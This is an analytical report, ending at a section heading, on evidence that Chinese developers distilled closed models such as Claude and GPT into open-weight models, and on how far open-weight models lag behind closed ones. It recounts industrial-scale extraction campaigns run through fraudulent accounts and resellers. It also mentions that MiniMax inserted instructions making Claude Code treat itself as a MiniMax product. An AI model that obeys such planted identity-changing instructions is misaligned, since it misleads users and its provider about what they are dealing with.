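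In the Olmo team's tests, R1's 32-billion-weight student solved 70.3% of the AIME problems from 2024 but only 56.3% of those from 2025, and its 7-billion-weight student fell from 54.9% to 40.2%. DeepSeek reports a much smaller drop for R1 itself, from 79.8% to 75%. At least some of the students' success on the 2024 problems probably came from training on the same questions or close variants. The 2025 problems may also have been harder for small models, but Olmo 3, which has 32 billion weights and went through a long run of RL, lost only 2.5 points between the two years. The 2025 scores are therefore the safer measure of what the students learned from R1.

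## Evidence that open-weight models were trained on closed models' outputs

Experiments showing that a student model would gain from a closed teacher's answers can't establish whether the companies behind the leading open-weight models used such answers. Strong evidence suggests that several Chinese companies collected closed models' answers in bulk, and published papers confirm that some Chinese teams trained models on them. Much less is known about which released models were trained on these answers, and how many of them were used.

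The evidence has gaps because each party sees only part of the process. A provider such as Anthropic sees the prompts sent to its model and some information about the sender, but it can't see what happens to the answers after it returns them. The open-weight model's developer knows what went into the training data but seldom publishes it. Government agencies may know more than either, through intelligence they don't disclose. Everyone else has only the finished model and can look for traces of the closed model in its outputs.

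### Records kept by Anthropic and OpenAI

In its February 2026 announcement, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. In a letter of 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, it made the same accusation against operators linked to Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* gives the letter's figures, and The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* describes the skills the prompts targeted.

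| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | software engineering, tasks with many steps |

Anthropic linked the first three companies to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and Alibaba to almost 25,000. In the letter, it called the Alibaba campaign "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date" (Quartz, 2026). That campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day. DeepSeek, the best known of the four companies, accounts for less than 1% of the February total, and MiniMax for about four-fifths.

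Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other AI companies had seen the same activity on their own systems. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent matching traffic at coordinated times, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers. The metadata on Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

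Anthropic infers that these companies wanted training data mainly from the content of their prompts, since a company could also query a rival's model heavily to run benchmarks or write its own software. Anthropic describes variations of a single prompt, a request for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, that arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Some of DeepSeek's prompts had Claude write safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders. An ordinary user has little reason to want such text in bulk, but a developer could use it to train a model to avoid those subjects.

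The MiniMax case comes closest to linking collection with training. Anthropic noticed the traffic before MiniMax had released the model it was working on, and matched the timing to MiniMax's public product roadmap. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A developer would hardly need 13 million exchanges just to compare its unfinished model with the latest competitor, though it might redirect traffic in a similar way for a few days.

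Nobody outside Anthropic can check these records. The company also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with all four developers and used its February announcement to argue for export controls on chips. The attributions look more reliable than the totals, because several kinds of technical evidence point to the same companies, while the totals depend on how Anthropic separated training traffic from other traffic. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed suspected distillation with unrelated customers' requests. An exchange can also be anything from a one-line reply to a long coding session, so converting the counts into tokens requires large assumptions.

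OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a memo of 12 February 2026 to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written software to collect American models' answers automatically for use in distillation, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. It also said that accounts associated with those employees had reached its models through intermediaries to hide where the requests came from. Code written to collect outputs for distillation would be better evidence of intent than heavy traffic, though OpenAI doesn't explain in the reported statement how it learned of the code. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek was using the outputs to train the next generation of R1, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

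The memo also covers organisations other than DeepSeek. In testimony to the same committee, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) quotes OpenAI as having seen behaviour consistent with distillation from "several major Chinese LLM providers" and some university laboratories. OpenAI also reported that, besides collecting answers, the companies had begun using its models to filter training data and to stand in for human feedback. Mahmood, who works at the conservative America First Policy Institute, adds that Google and xAI have accused Chinese companies as well.

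The accused companies have said little about the accusations, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba immediately answered reporters' questions. An analysis from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai treats the accusations as part of a coordinated American policy effort, and notes that the Frontier Model Forum began as a body for safety research and only later became a channel for detecting distillation. That may help explain when and why the American companies made the accusations, but it isn't evidence about whether the accounts existed or who ran them.

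### The American agencies' advisory

The US government published its own findings on 8 September 2026, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). The agencies name the four companies that Anthropic had accused and add StepFun and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. They say the six have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the "core" of their development strategy.

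The agencies go further than the providers by naming many of the student models. According to them, Moonshot used GPT-4o's outputs for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5's for Kimi K3, MiniMax used several Claude and Gemini models for M2, and StepFun used Claude and GPT-5 models for Step 4. If correct, these statements would connect the collection of outputs to training, which Anthropic's records mostly don't do. But the passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills without explaining how the agencies know. The agencies may have their own intelligence, or they may be relying partly on the providers' logs, which would make the advisory weaker independent confirmation.

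The agencies write that DeepSeek drew on twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but most of those models came out after DeepSeek had released both.

| First public release | Model | Role in the agencies' account |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | teacher |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | teacher |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | student |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | student |
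| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 | teacher |
| March and April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | teachers |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | teacher |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | teacher |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | teachers |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | teacher |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match any product that OpenAI has sold.

The agencies may mean later versions, since DeepSeek kept the names V3 and R1 for its updates. It released a revised V3 in March 2025, a revised R1 in May, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) mentions that after the May update to R1, some developers accused DeepSeek of using Gemini. Even if the agencies do mean later versions, the stated period must be wrong, because GPT-5 and two of the Claude models came out after mid-2025.

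The dates matter most for the original R1, which alarmed Washington and investors in January 2025. Of the teacher models on the agencies' list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller relative were available in time, and none of them produced long reasoning traces of the kind R1 is known for. The list doesn't include OpenAI's o1, the most obvious candidate for a teacher of reasoning. The advisory therefore adds little support for the House committee's 2025 judgement that it was "highly likely" DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models to create R1.

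The MiniMax entry has the same problem on a smaller scale, since Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, a few weeks after M2. Moonshot's list contains other oddities. Gpt-oss-20b is listed as a target, but OpenAI published its weights in August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use them, so Moonshot needed neither an account nor permission. The list also includes GPT-3, from 2020, and counts one Google image model twice, once under its official name and once under its nickname, Nano Banana. The agencies may have compiled these lists from records of model names without much checking. These slips don't discredit the finding that the campaigns took place, but they are a reason not to rely on any single entry.

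The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. DeepSeek had stated in its V3 report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The agencies base their claim that distillation is the "core" of Chinese development on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A large campaign is good evidence that a company wanted the data, but weak evidence of how much the data helped.

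Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, rejected the advisory the next day as unfounded accusations and smears, and attributed China's progress in AI to technological self-reliance. The ministry didn't address the allegations about particular companies or dispute the description of how requests reached the American models (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). None of the six companies was known to have answered those points either.

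### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

The advisory's most disputed claim concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026 and which became the strongest open-weight model to date. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of American models, including Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's flagship. The agencies repeated the accusation in September, writing that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3.

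Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied to Kratsios that the accusation would mean Moonshot had trained a new frontier model in just 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his post and several AI researchers who objected that officials had given no evidence.

Xian's dates omit Fable 5's first release in June, which Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports. The US government restricted the model on 12 June, going by the dates in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, and it returned on 1 July. K3 came out on 16 July, so Moonshot could have had access to Fable 5 for up to twelve days in June and another fifteen in July.

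Those four weeks are far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but a developer can use a teacher model's outputs without doing that. The outputs enter mostly in post-training, which took nine of the 56 days in Olmo 3's run. They can also be collected quickly. At the rate Anthropic reports for the Alibaba campaign, fifteen days would yield more than nine million exchanges, while the largest OpenThoughts dataset had 1.2 million examples. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights to Olmo's 32 billion, so its post-training probably took longer and was well advanced by July. The dates rule out the use of Fable 5's outputs in K3's pre-training and make a large role in its post-training unlikely, but the outputs could have been added late.

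Lambert also doubts that distillation mattered much, but he bases this on the model's quality rather than on timing. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3* he writes that if distillation of American closed models contributed, it was "at most to a relatively small degree". He points to Moonshot's engineering, including two changes to the model's architecture and a design that uses only 16 of its 896 specialised sub-networks at a time. Moonshot reports that these changes, together with better training methods and data, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computing power into ability. A developer can't copy an architecture from a closed model's answers, so distillation can't explain the gains from these design changes. But Moonshot's figure also reflects better data, which could include distilled text. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) argues that K3 is too close to the best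 American models for distillation alone to explain its performance. Moonshot could still have used a good deal of distillation.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, thinks that distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable 5, is clearly part of the explanation for K3 but "clearly nothing close to the whole story". One of his reasons is that K3's post-training seems closer to the American frontier than its pre-training does. Help from a teacher model in the later stages would produce this pattern, but a company with few chips and good researchers might also achieve it without a teacher, since pre-training takes the most computing.

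Mowshowitz also passes on a more specific hypothesis, that K3 may be weak at cybersecurity because it was trained on the outputs of Fable 5, which refuses cybersecurity tasks and so would have provided few examples. One tester had found K3 strangely weak in this area for a model that codes so well. However, Fable 5 also refused most of the questions in GeneBench-Pro, a test of judgement in computational biology, and K3 did better on that test than Claude Opus and GPT-5.5. If gaps in Fable 5's answers had shaped K3, it should have struggled there too, unless Moonshot found the material elsewhere.

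K3's preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, falls exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. A large boost from Fable 5 should have lifted the score above the trend. This comparison can't measure the contribution of earlier Claude models, because the trend would already include their influence.

The argument about Fable 5 has drawn attention away from older and better-documented accusations. In February, about five months before K3 appeared, Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot and said Moonshot had tried in a later phase to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. The agencies also list five earlier Claude models among the models whose outputs Moonshot trained on. Xian's reply does not address these accusations. Even if Moonshot never used Fable 5's outputs, it could have trained K3 on outputs from the earlier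 Claude models.

### What developers have disclosed

Some developers state in their own papers that they trained on a closed model's answers, which settles the question for those models. In November 2026, Reuters reported on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into industry, where companies have built software to automate it and hired people to prepare the data (carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

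In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and compiled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, and trained a smaller model to organise such work.

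These papers describe research projects on a modest scale, and the Shanghai experiment used a modified Qwen, so it isn't evidence about Alibaba's original. An April 2025 paper by Alibaba's own researchers is stronger evidence. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored it, and trained smaller Qwen models on the result. The paper shows that people inside a leading developer had a working process for this and saw no need to hide it. It isn't publicly known whether the same material went into the Qwen models that Alibaba released. Alibaba, Meituan and the university did not respond to Reuters.

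A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal of distillation is economic, because a team can pay for one expensive query to an American model and reuse the answer many times. A US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

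Chinese officials have defended the practice without discussing particular cases. According to a US official, they called distillation a standard technique at a meeting with US Commerce Department officials in Chengdu in July 2026, and said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft. The government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage companies to use distillation to make AI cheaper, but don't instruct them to distil American models.

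DeepSeek has given the most detailed account of any accused company. In the expanded version of its R1 report, it said that the data for V3's base model came from ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3 might have learned indirectly, but said it had not deliberately included synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of pre-training. This account is hard to check without the data, and it covers later training less well than it covers the base model. In its first R1 report, DeepSeek said that R1's training started with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, which it had collected partly by prompting "models" that it didn't name.

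Mahmood claims that DeepSeek's researchers probably generated a few thousand samples from American models, and he cites DeepSeek's paper as support. The paper gives a number consistent with his claim but doesn't identify OpenAI as the source. R1-Zero supports DeepSeek's case because it learned to reason without worked solutions from any teacher. R1's main advance can therefore be explained without copied reasoning, though OpenAI's text could still have helped with style, readability or other subjects.

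American companies have also distilled one another's models. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, testified that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's. His admission is stronger evidence than a rival's records because he had nothing to gain from it, although "partly" leaves the amount unclear. The agencies list Grok 4 among DeepSeek's teachers and a Grok coding model among Moonshot's, so some of what Chinese developers took from xAI may have come originally from OpenAI.

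### Models that misstate who made them

Some open-weight models give the wrong answer when asked which company made them. When DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, it often identified itself as ChatGPT, and other open-weight models have told users they are Claude. Mahmood treats V3's mistake as a sign of how much DeepSeek had distilled.

A model can learn to call itself ChatGPT even if its developer never sent a prompt to OpenAI. A language model has no record of its origins, and it completes the words "I am" with whatever its training has made probable. Developers usually teach a model its name with a few examples in post-training, or put the name in hidden instructions before each conversation. Without these, the model's answer depends on the rest of its training data. By late 2024, the web held two years of text copied from ChatGPT, much of it showing an assistant introducing itself,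 so a model trained only on web pages could easily learn to introduce itself as ChatGPT. DeepSeek's account of its data implies this explanation. A model can also learn the name from a public dataset of conversations, or from another open-weight model that had already learned it.

A model giving the wrong name for itself is therefore evidence of distillation only to the extent that distillation makes this more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all models deliberately trained on ChatGPT's answers would call themselves ChatGPT, and that a fifth of models trained only on web data would too. Hearing the wrong name would then multiply the odds of deliberate distillation by 2.5, turning even odds into a probability of about 71%. The name alone would not prove deliberate distillation. "Claude" is probably a stronger sign than "ChatGPT", because there is less of Claude's text on the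 web, though the amount has been growing.

A model that names itself correctly provides even weaker evidence of how it was trained, because a developer can remove every mention of "Claude" from a dataset with one line of code or prevent the name from appearing in the first place. The agencies report that MiniMax inserted instructions meant to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, treat itself as a MiniMax product. Answers collected that way would have carried the name MiniMax.

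Similarities in style present the same difficulty. K3 scored almost at Claude's level on a test of flattery, and Mowshowitz wonders whether distillation is the reason, but developers who train for similar goals can also end up with models that behave similarly. If a provider planted a statistical fingerprint in its model's answers and the fingerprint then appeared in another model, chance or web data would be a much less likely explanation.

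## How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones

In 2026 the best open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models had three to eight months earlier, depending on who measured them and on what tests. This delay, called the capability lag, has become part of the dispute over distillation because some US officials attribute the narrow gap mainly to copying.

### Two ways to measure a lag

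Most estimates of the lag measure the time between the dates on which a closed model and an open-weight model first reached the same level of performance. Anyone can do this with the scores Epoch AI publishes on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The first closed model in Epoch AI's table to reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. K2.6 was therefore 153 days, or about five months, behind.

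The other method starts from the difference in scores and divides it by the yearly rate of progress. Three days after K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, or 7.8 points more. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate 7.8 points take 6.6 months. The two methods also disagree on Epoch AI's averages for January to May 2026, which were four months and 8 points:

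$$\frac{8 \text{ points}}{14 \text{ points per year}} \times 12 \approx 6.9 \text{ months}$$

The methods disagree because the best closed score rises in jumps, when companies release new models weeks or months apart, rather than at a constant rate. It went from 150.0, with GPT-5 in August 2025, to 153.5 with Gemini 3 Pro. Subtraction counts K2.6's lag from Gemini 3 Pro's release, although K2.6 scored only 151.6. A straight line between the two closed models reaches 151.6 around 24 September 2025. Counting from then gives K2.6 a lag of 6.8 months, close to the result of the division.

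The methods also compare the open-weight model with different closed models. Subtraction uses an old one, while the score gap uses the newest. When GPT-5.5 Pro came out, the score gap grew from 6.1 to 7.8 points in a day, but K2.6's lag in time grew by only one day.

Estimating the lag by dividing the gap in points by the rate of progress is also sensitive to the rate used. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is a gain of nearly 15 points over GPT-5.5 Pro in 200 days, or about 27 points a year. At that rate, an 8-point gap equals less than four months of progress. The comparison is rough because index scores can change as new test results come in.

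Estimating the lag by subtracting dates depends on what counts as a match. A strict reading of Epoch AI's table puts Kimi K2.5 173 days behind and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 243 days behind, so the published average of four months probably allows for near-matches. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for K2.6 runs from 148.4, a level that closed models passed more than eight months earlier, to 159.3, almost the score of GPT-5.5 Pro. Some of that uncertainty affects all models alike, so the lag is less uncertain than this range suggests, but differences of a month or two between estimates still mean little.

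Neither method shows how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated that Kimi K3 was about five months behind in July 2026, but that Chinese models would need about eleven months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. The second figure is a forecast that depends on recent trends continuing.

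### The latest estimates

The most recent overall estimate is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), who calculated the lag from scores on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, with 323 points, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led all models with 368 points.

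The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot had been selling access to it since 23 October, and counting from that date gives a lag of 52 days. The November date matters more to people who want to modify a model or run it themselves, but the October date is a better guide to what Moonshot could build.

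The choice of index can matter more than the choice of dates. Estimates for Kimi K3 at its release in July 2026 differ by a factor of five:

| Index and method | Kimi K3's lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, nearest closed models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, subtraction | 3.1 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, nearest closed models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
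| Epoch Capabilities Index, trend lines | 6.1 |

The third figure is Raschka's, and scaling01 calculated the others. Agentic tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and Moonshot's models are strong at both. The ECI estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then finds the ability level that best explains a model's scores on all of them. scaling01 considers the Intelligence Index a guide to everyday usefulness and the ECI a better guide to general ability. That seems fair, though K3's ECI score was preliminary and based on few tests.

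K3.1 Pro did even better on the Intelligence Index. According to Willison, as of October the open-weight model scored 55, behind only one closed model, Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53.

### Differences between skills

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models, tests several skills separately and then combines them. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind and roughly level with GPT-5. CAISI (2026) treats models like students sitting an examination. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the probability of success is

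$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results, giving equal weight to five fields. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and every 200 points of additional ability triple its odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

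In July CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which it judged probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its overall ability at the level of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cybersecurity skills at the level of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. These are some of the scores from the two evaluations, in per cent:

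| Test | Skill | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics | public | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| GPQA Diamond | science | public | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | repairing software | public | 74 | 75 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive | cybersecurity | public | 32 | 39 | 71 |
| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language | private | 44 | 42 | 78 |
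| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract puzzles | partly private | 46 | not tested | 79 |

The open-weight models score almost as well as closed ones on mathematics and science tests that have become too easy to separate strong models. GPT-5.5 solved every problem on another of CAISI's mathematics tests. Open-weight models still lag on harder mathematics. scaling01 notes that K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems. However, K3 beat every closed model at building web pages and was at the frontier in writing efficient code for AI chips.

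The lag also tends to be longer on tasks with many steps. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports results from two kinds of cybersecurity test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

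Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the best American models. It reached step 17 of the same attack on average, while they reached step 28.5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also covers 41 tasks that involve exploiting real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never gained full control of that software, while the strongest models did so on about 20 of the tasks.

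In spring 2026, closed models made an unusually large jump in cybersecurity with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and open-weight models took months to follow. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compared models on a version of the ECI limited to cybersecurity. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

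The same is true outside cybersecurity. On Epoch AI's test of whether models can reason about IKEA furniture assembly from photographs, open-weight models trail closed ones by about seven months. The best score on this test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. When scores rise that fast, a model seven months behind gets many more answers wrong. However, the test has only 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture, so the estimate is less reliable than one based on many benchmarks.

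### How the lag has changed since 2023

Open-weight models were much further behind in 2023. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, compared open-weight and closed models on a different set of tests for each period, scaling scores so that the best result was 100. Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, scored 39.9, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By this measure, no open-weight model caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, about 17 months after GPT-3.5 Turbo came out. In December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 came within 1.4 points of GPT-4o, which was then seven months old.

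DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025, and Raschka puts it 130 days behind. OpenAI had released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, 130 days earlier, on 12 September 2024. The lag had shrunk from well over a year to about four months. R1 drew so much attention partly because o1-preview had seemed to give closed models a new lead, and an open-weight developer had matched it within months.

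Raschka's figures complicate this history, because he puts Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind closed models, a shorter lag than R1's. Counting back 71 days from Llama's release gives 13 May 2024, the day GPT-4o was released. His series starts that month, so it may leave out an earlier closed model that had already reached Llama's level.

The lag has not changed much since R1. Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months and about 7 points in October 2025, and four months and 8 points the following May. In cybersecurity, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three new simulated attacks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap had "broadly held".

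The lag stays constant only if open-weight models improve about as fast as closed ones. In July 2026 scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's models were gaining 25 ECI points a year, Z.ai's 16, and OpenAI's and Moonshot's about 14 each. If those rates held, Chinese models would never catch up with the best American ones. The same method applied to the Intelligence Index predicts that Chinese models will overtake them in late 2027. Neither forecast deserves much weight, because they reach opposite conclusions about the same companies' models.

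### What distorts the measurements

Developers can make the lag look shorter by choosing which tests to report. V4 Pro is about two months behind on DeepSeek's own results and eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, and V4 Pro did worst on several that DeepSeek had not reported. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks, and that none tested cybersecurity or the handling of very long documents.

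A developer can also tune a model to well-known tests, even without cheating, because a team may naturally choose reinforcement learning tasks that resemble them. Test questions can also slip into the training data. In either case, the model's score rises by more than its general ability. American developers do some of this too, so it distorts the measured lag only to the extent that open-weight developers do more of it.

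CAISI's results fit this explanation but don't prove it. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, and by 34 on the private PortBench. But it trailed by 39 on CTF-Archive, whose questions are public. PortBench and CTF-Archive both contain long, difficult tasks, which may explain much of the gap. More private tests would help separate the two explanations. Such tests are scarce because they are expensive to write, and because an evaluator who sends the questions to a developer's own service risks revealing them to the developer. CAISI avoided this risk with GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running the model on its own servers.

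Unreleased closed models distort the measure in the other direction, making the lag look shorter, because Raschka and others count only publicly available models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but limited it to selected partners. Nearly six months later, its researchers wrote that GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattacks without human help (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, according to its published documentation, so counting from then adds six weeks to the lag. scaling01 suspects that K3 looked so close to the frontier in July partly because American companies were holding back stronger models. Open-weight developers may also have unreleased models, which would offset some of the difference.

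Evaluators' settings can also favour or disadvantage open-weight models. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated them because it didn't search for the best set-up for each one. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and the model's scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. CAISI also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers can't do that, so on sensitive tasks open-weight models may be less far behind the versions those customers can use.

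Comparisons of ability usually leave out price. On cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for V4 Pro. A user could run V4 Pro about 45 times for the same money. Repeated attempts are one way to use more inference compute, the computing that produces a model's answers. They help most when a program can pick out the correct answer, and on such tasks the lag could be considerably smaller at equal cost. V4 Pro is an extreme case, however. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and K3.1 Pro costs as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

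Cheap answers are also a poor measure of how much computing power a country or company has. scaling01 argues that the lag, as usually measured, understates the American lead because developers with more chips can run many more copies of a model at once. This is a reasonable point about national capacity, but it matters less to someone deciding whether a downloaded model can do a particular job.

### What a short lag can't establish

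Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 64 days after Anthropic released the closed model at the same level on Raschka's index. A developer could produce a lag of that length by adding a rival's answers late in post-training, by relying on its own experiments and published research and finishing two months later, or by building most of the model independently and using a rival's answers to improve particular skills. The release dates and test scores could be the same in all three cases.

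## How much of open-weight progress comes from closed models' outputs

Measuring how much distillation contributes to open-weight models requires knowing how much later the same models would have arrived without training on closed models' outputs, and nobody has measured that delay. US agencies call distillation the core of Chinese companies' strategy, while several people who train models think that losing it would slow those companies only briefly. The most careful public estimate, from Epoch AI, falls between these views but rests on little evidence.

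The delay also depends on what developers would have done instead. Chinese companies would lose less if closed models became unavailable tomorrow than if those models had never existed, because the web already contains a lot of text from closed models and developers can now train on the outputs of open-weight models instead. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines pre-trained its Inkling model independently, then used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin supervised fine-tuning. If Kimi K2.5 was trained on Claude's outputs, some of Claude's influence may have reached Inkling even if Thinking Machines never prompted Claude.

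Distillation is also only one way Chinese developers benefit from American technology. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists smuggled chips, purchased reinforcement learning tasks, espionage, returning researchers and American models' help with research. The last is easy to confuse with distillation, but an engineer who writes training software with Claude benefits even if none of its answers enter a training set. In Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, Zhang Chi, who worked at the lab from 2025 to 2026, describes how widespread Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code is.

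### Epoch AI's estimate

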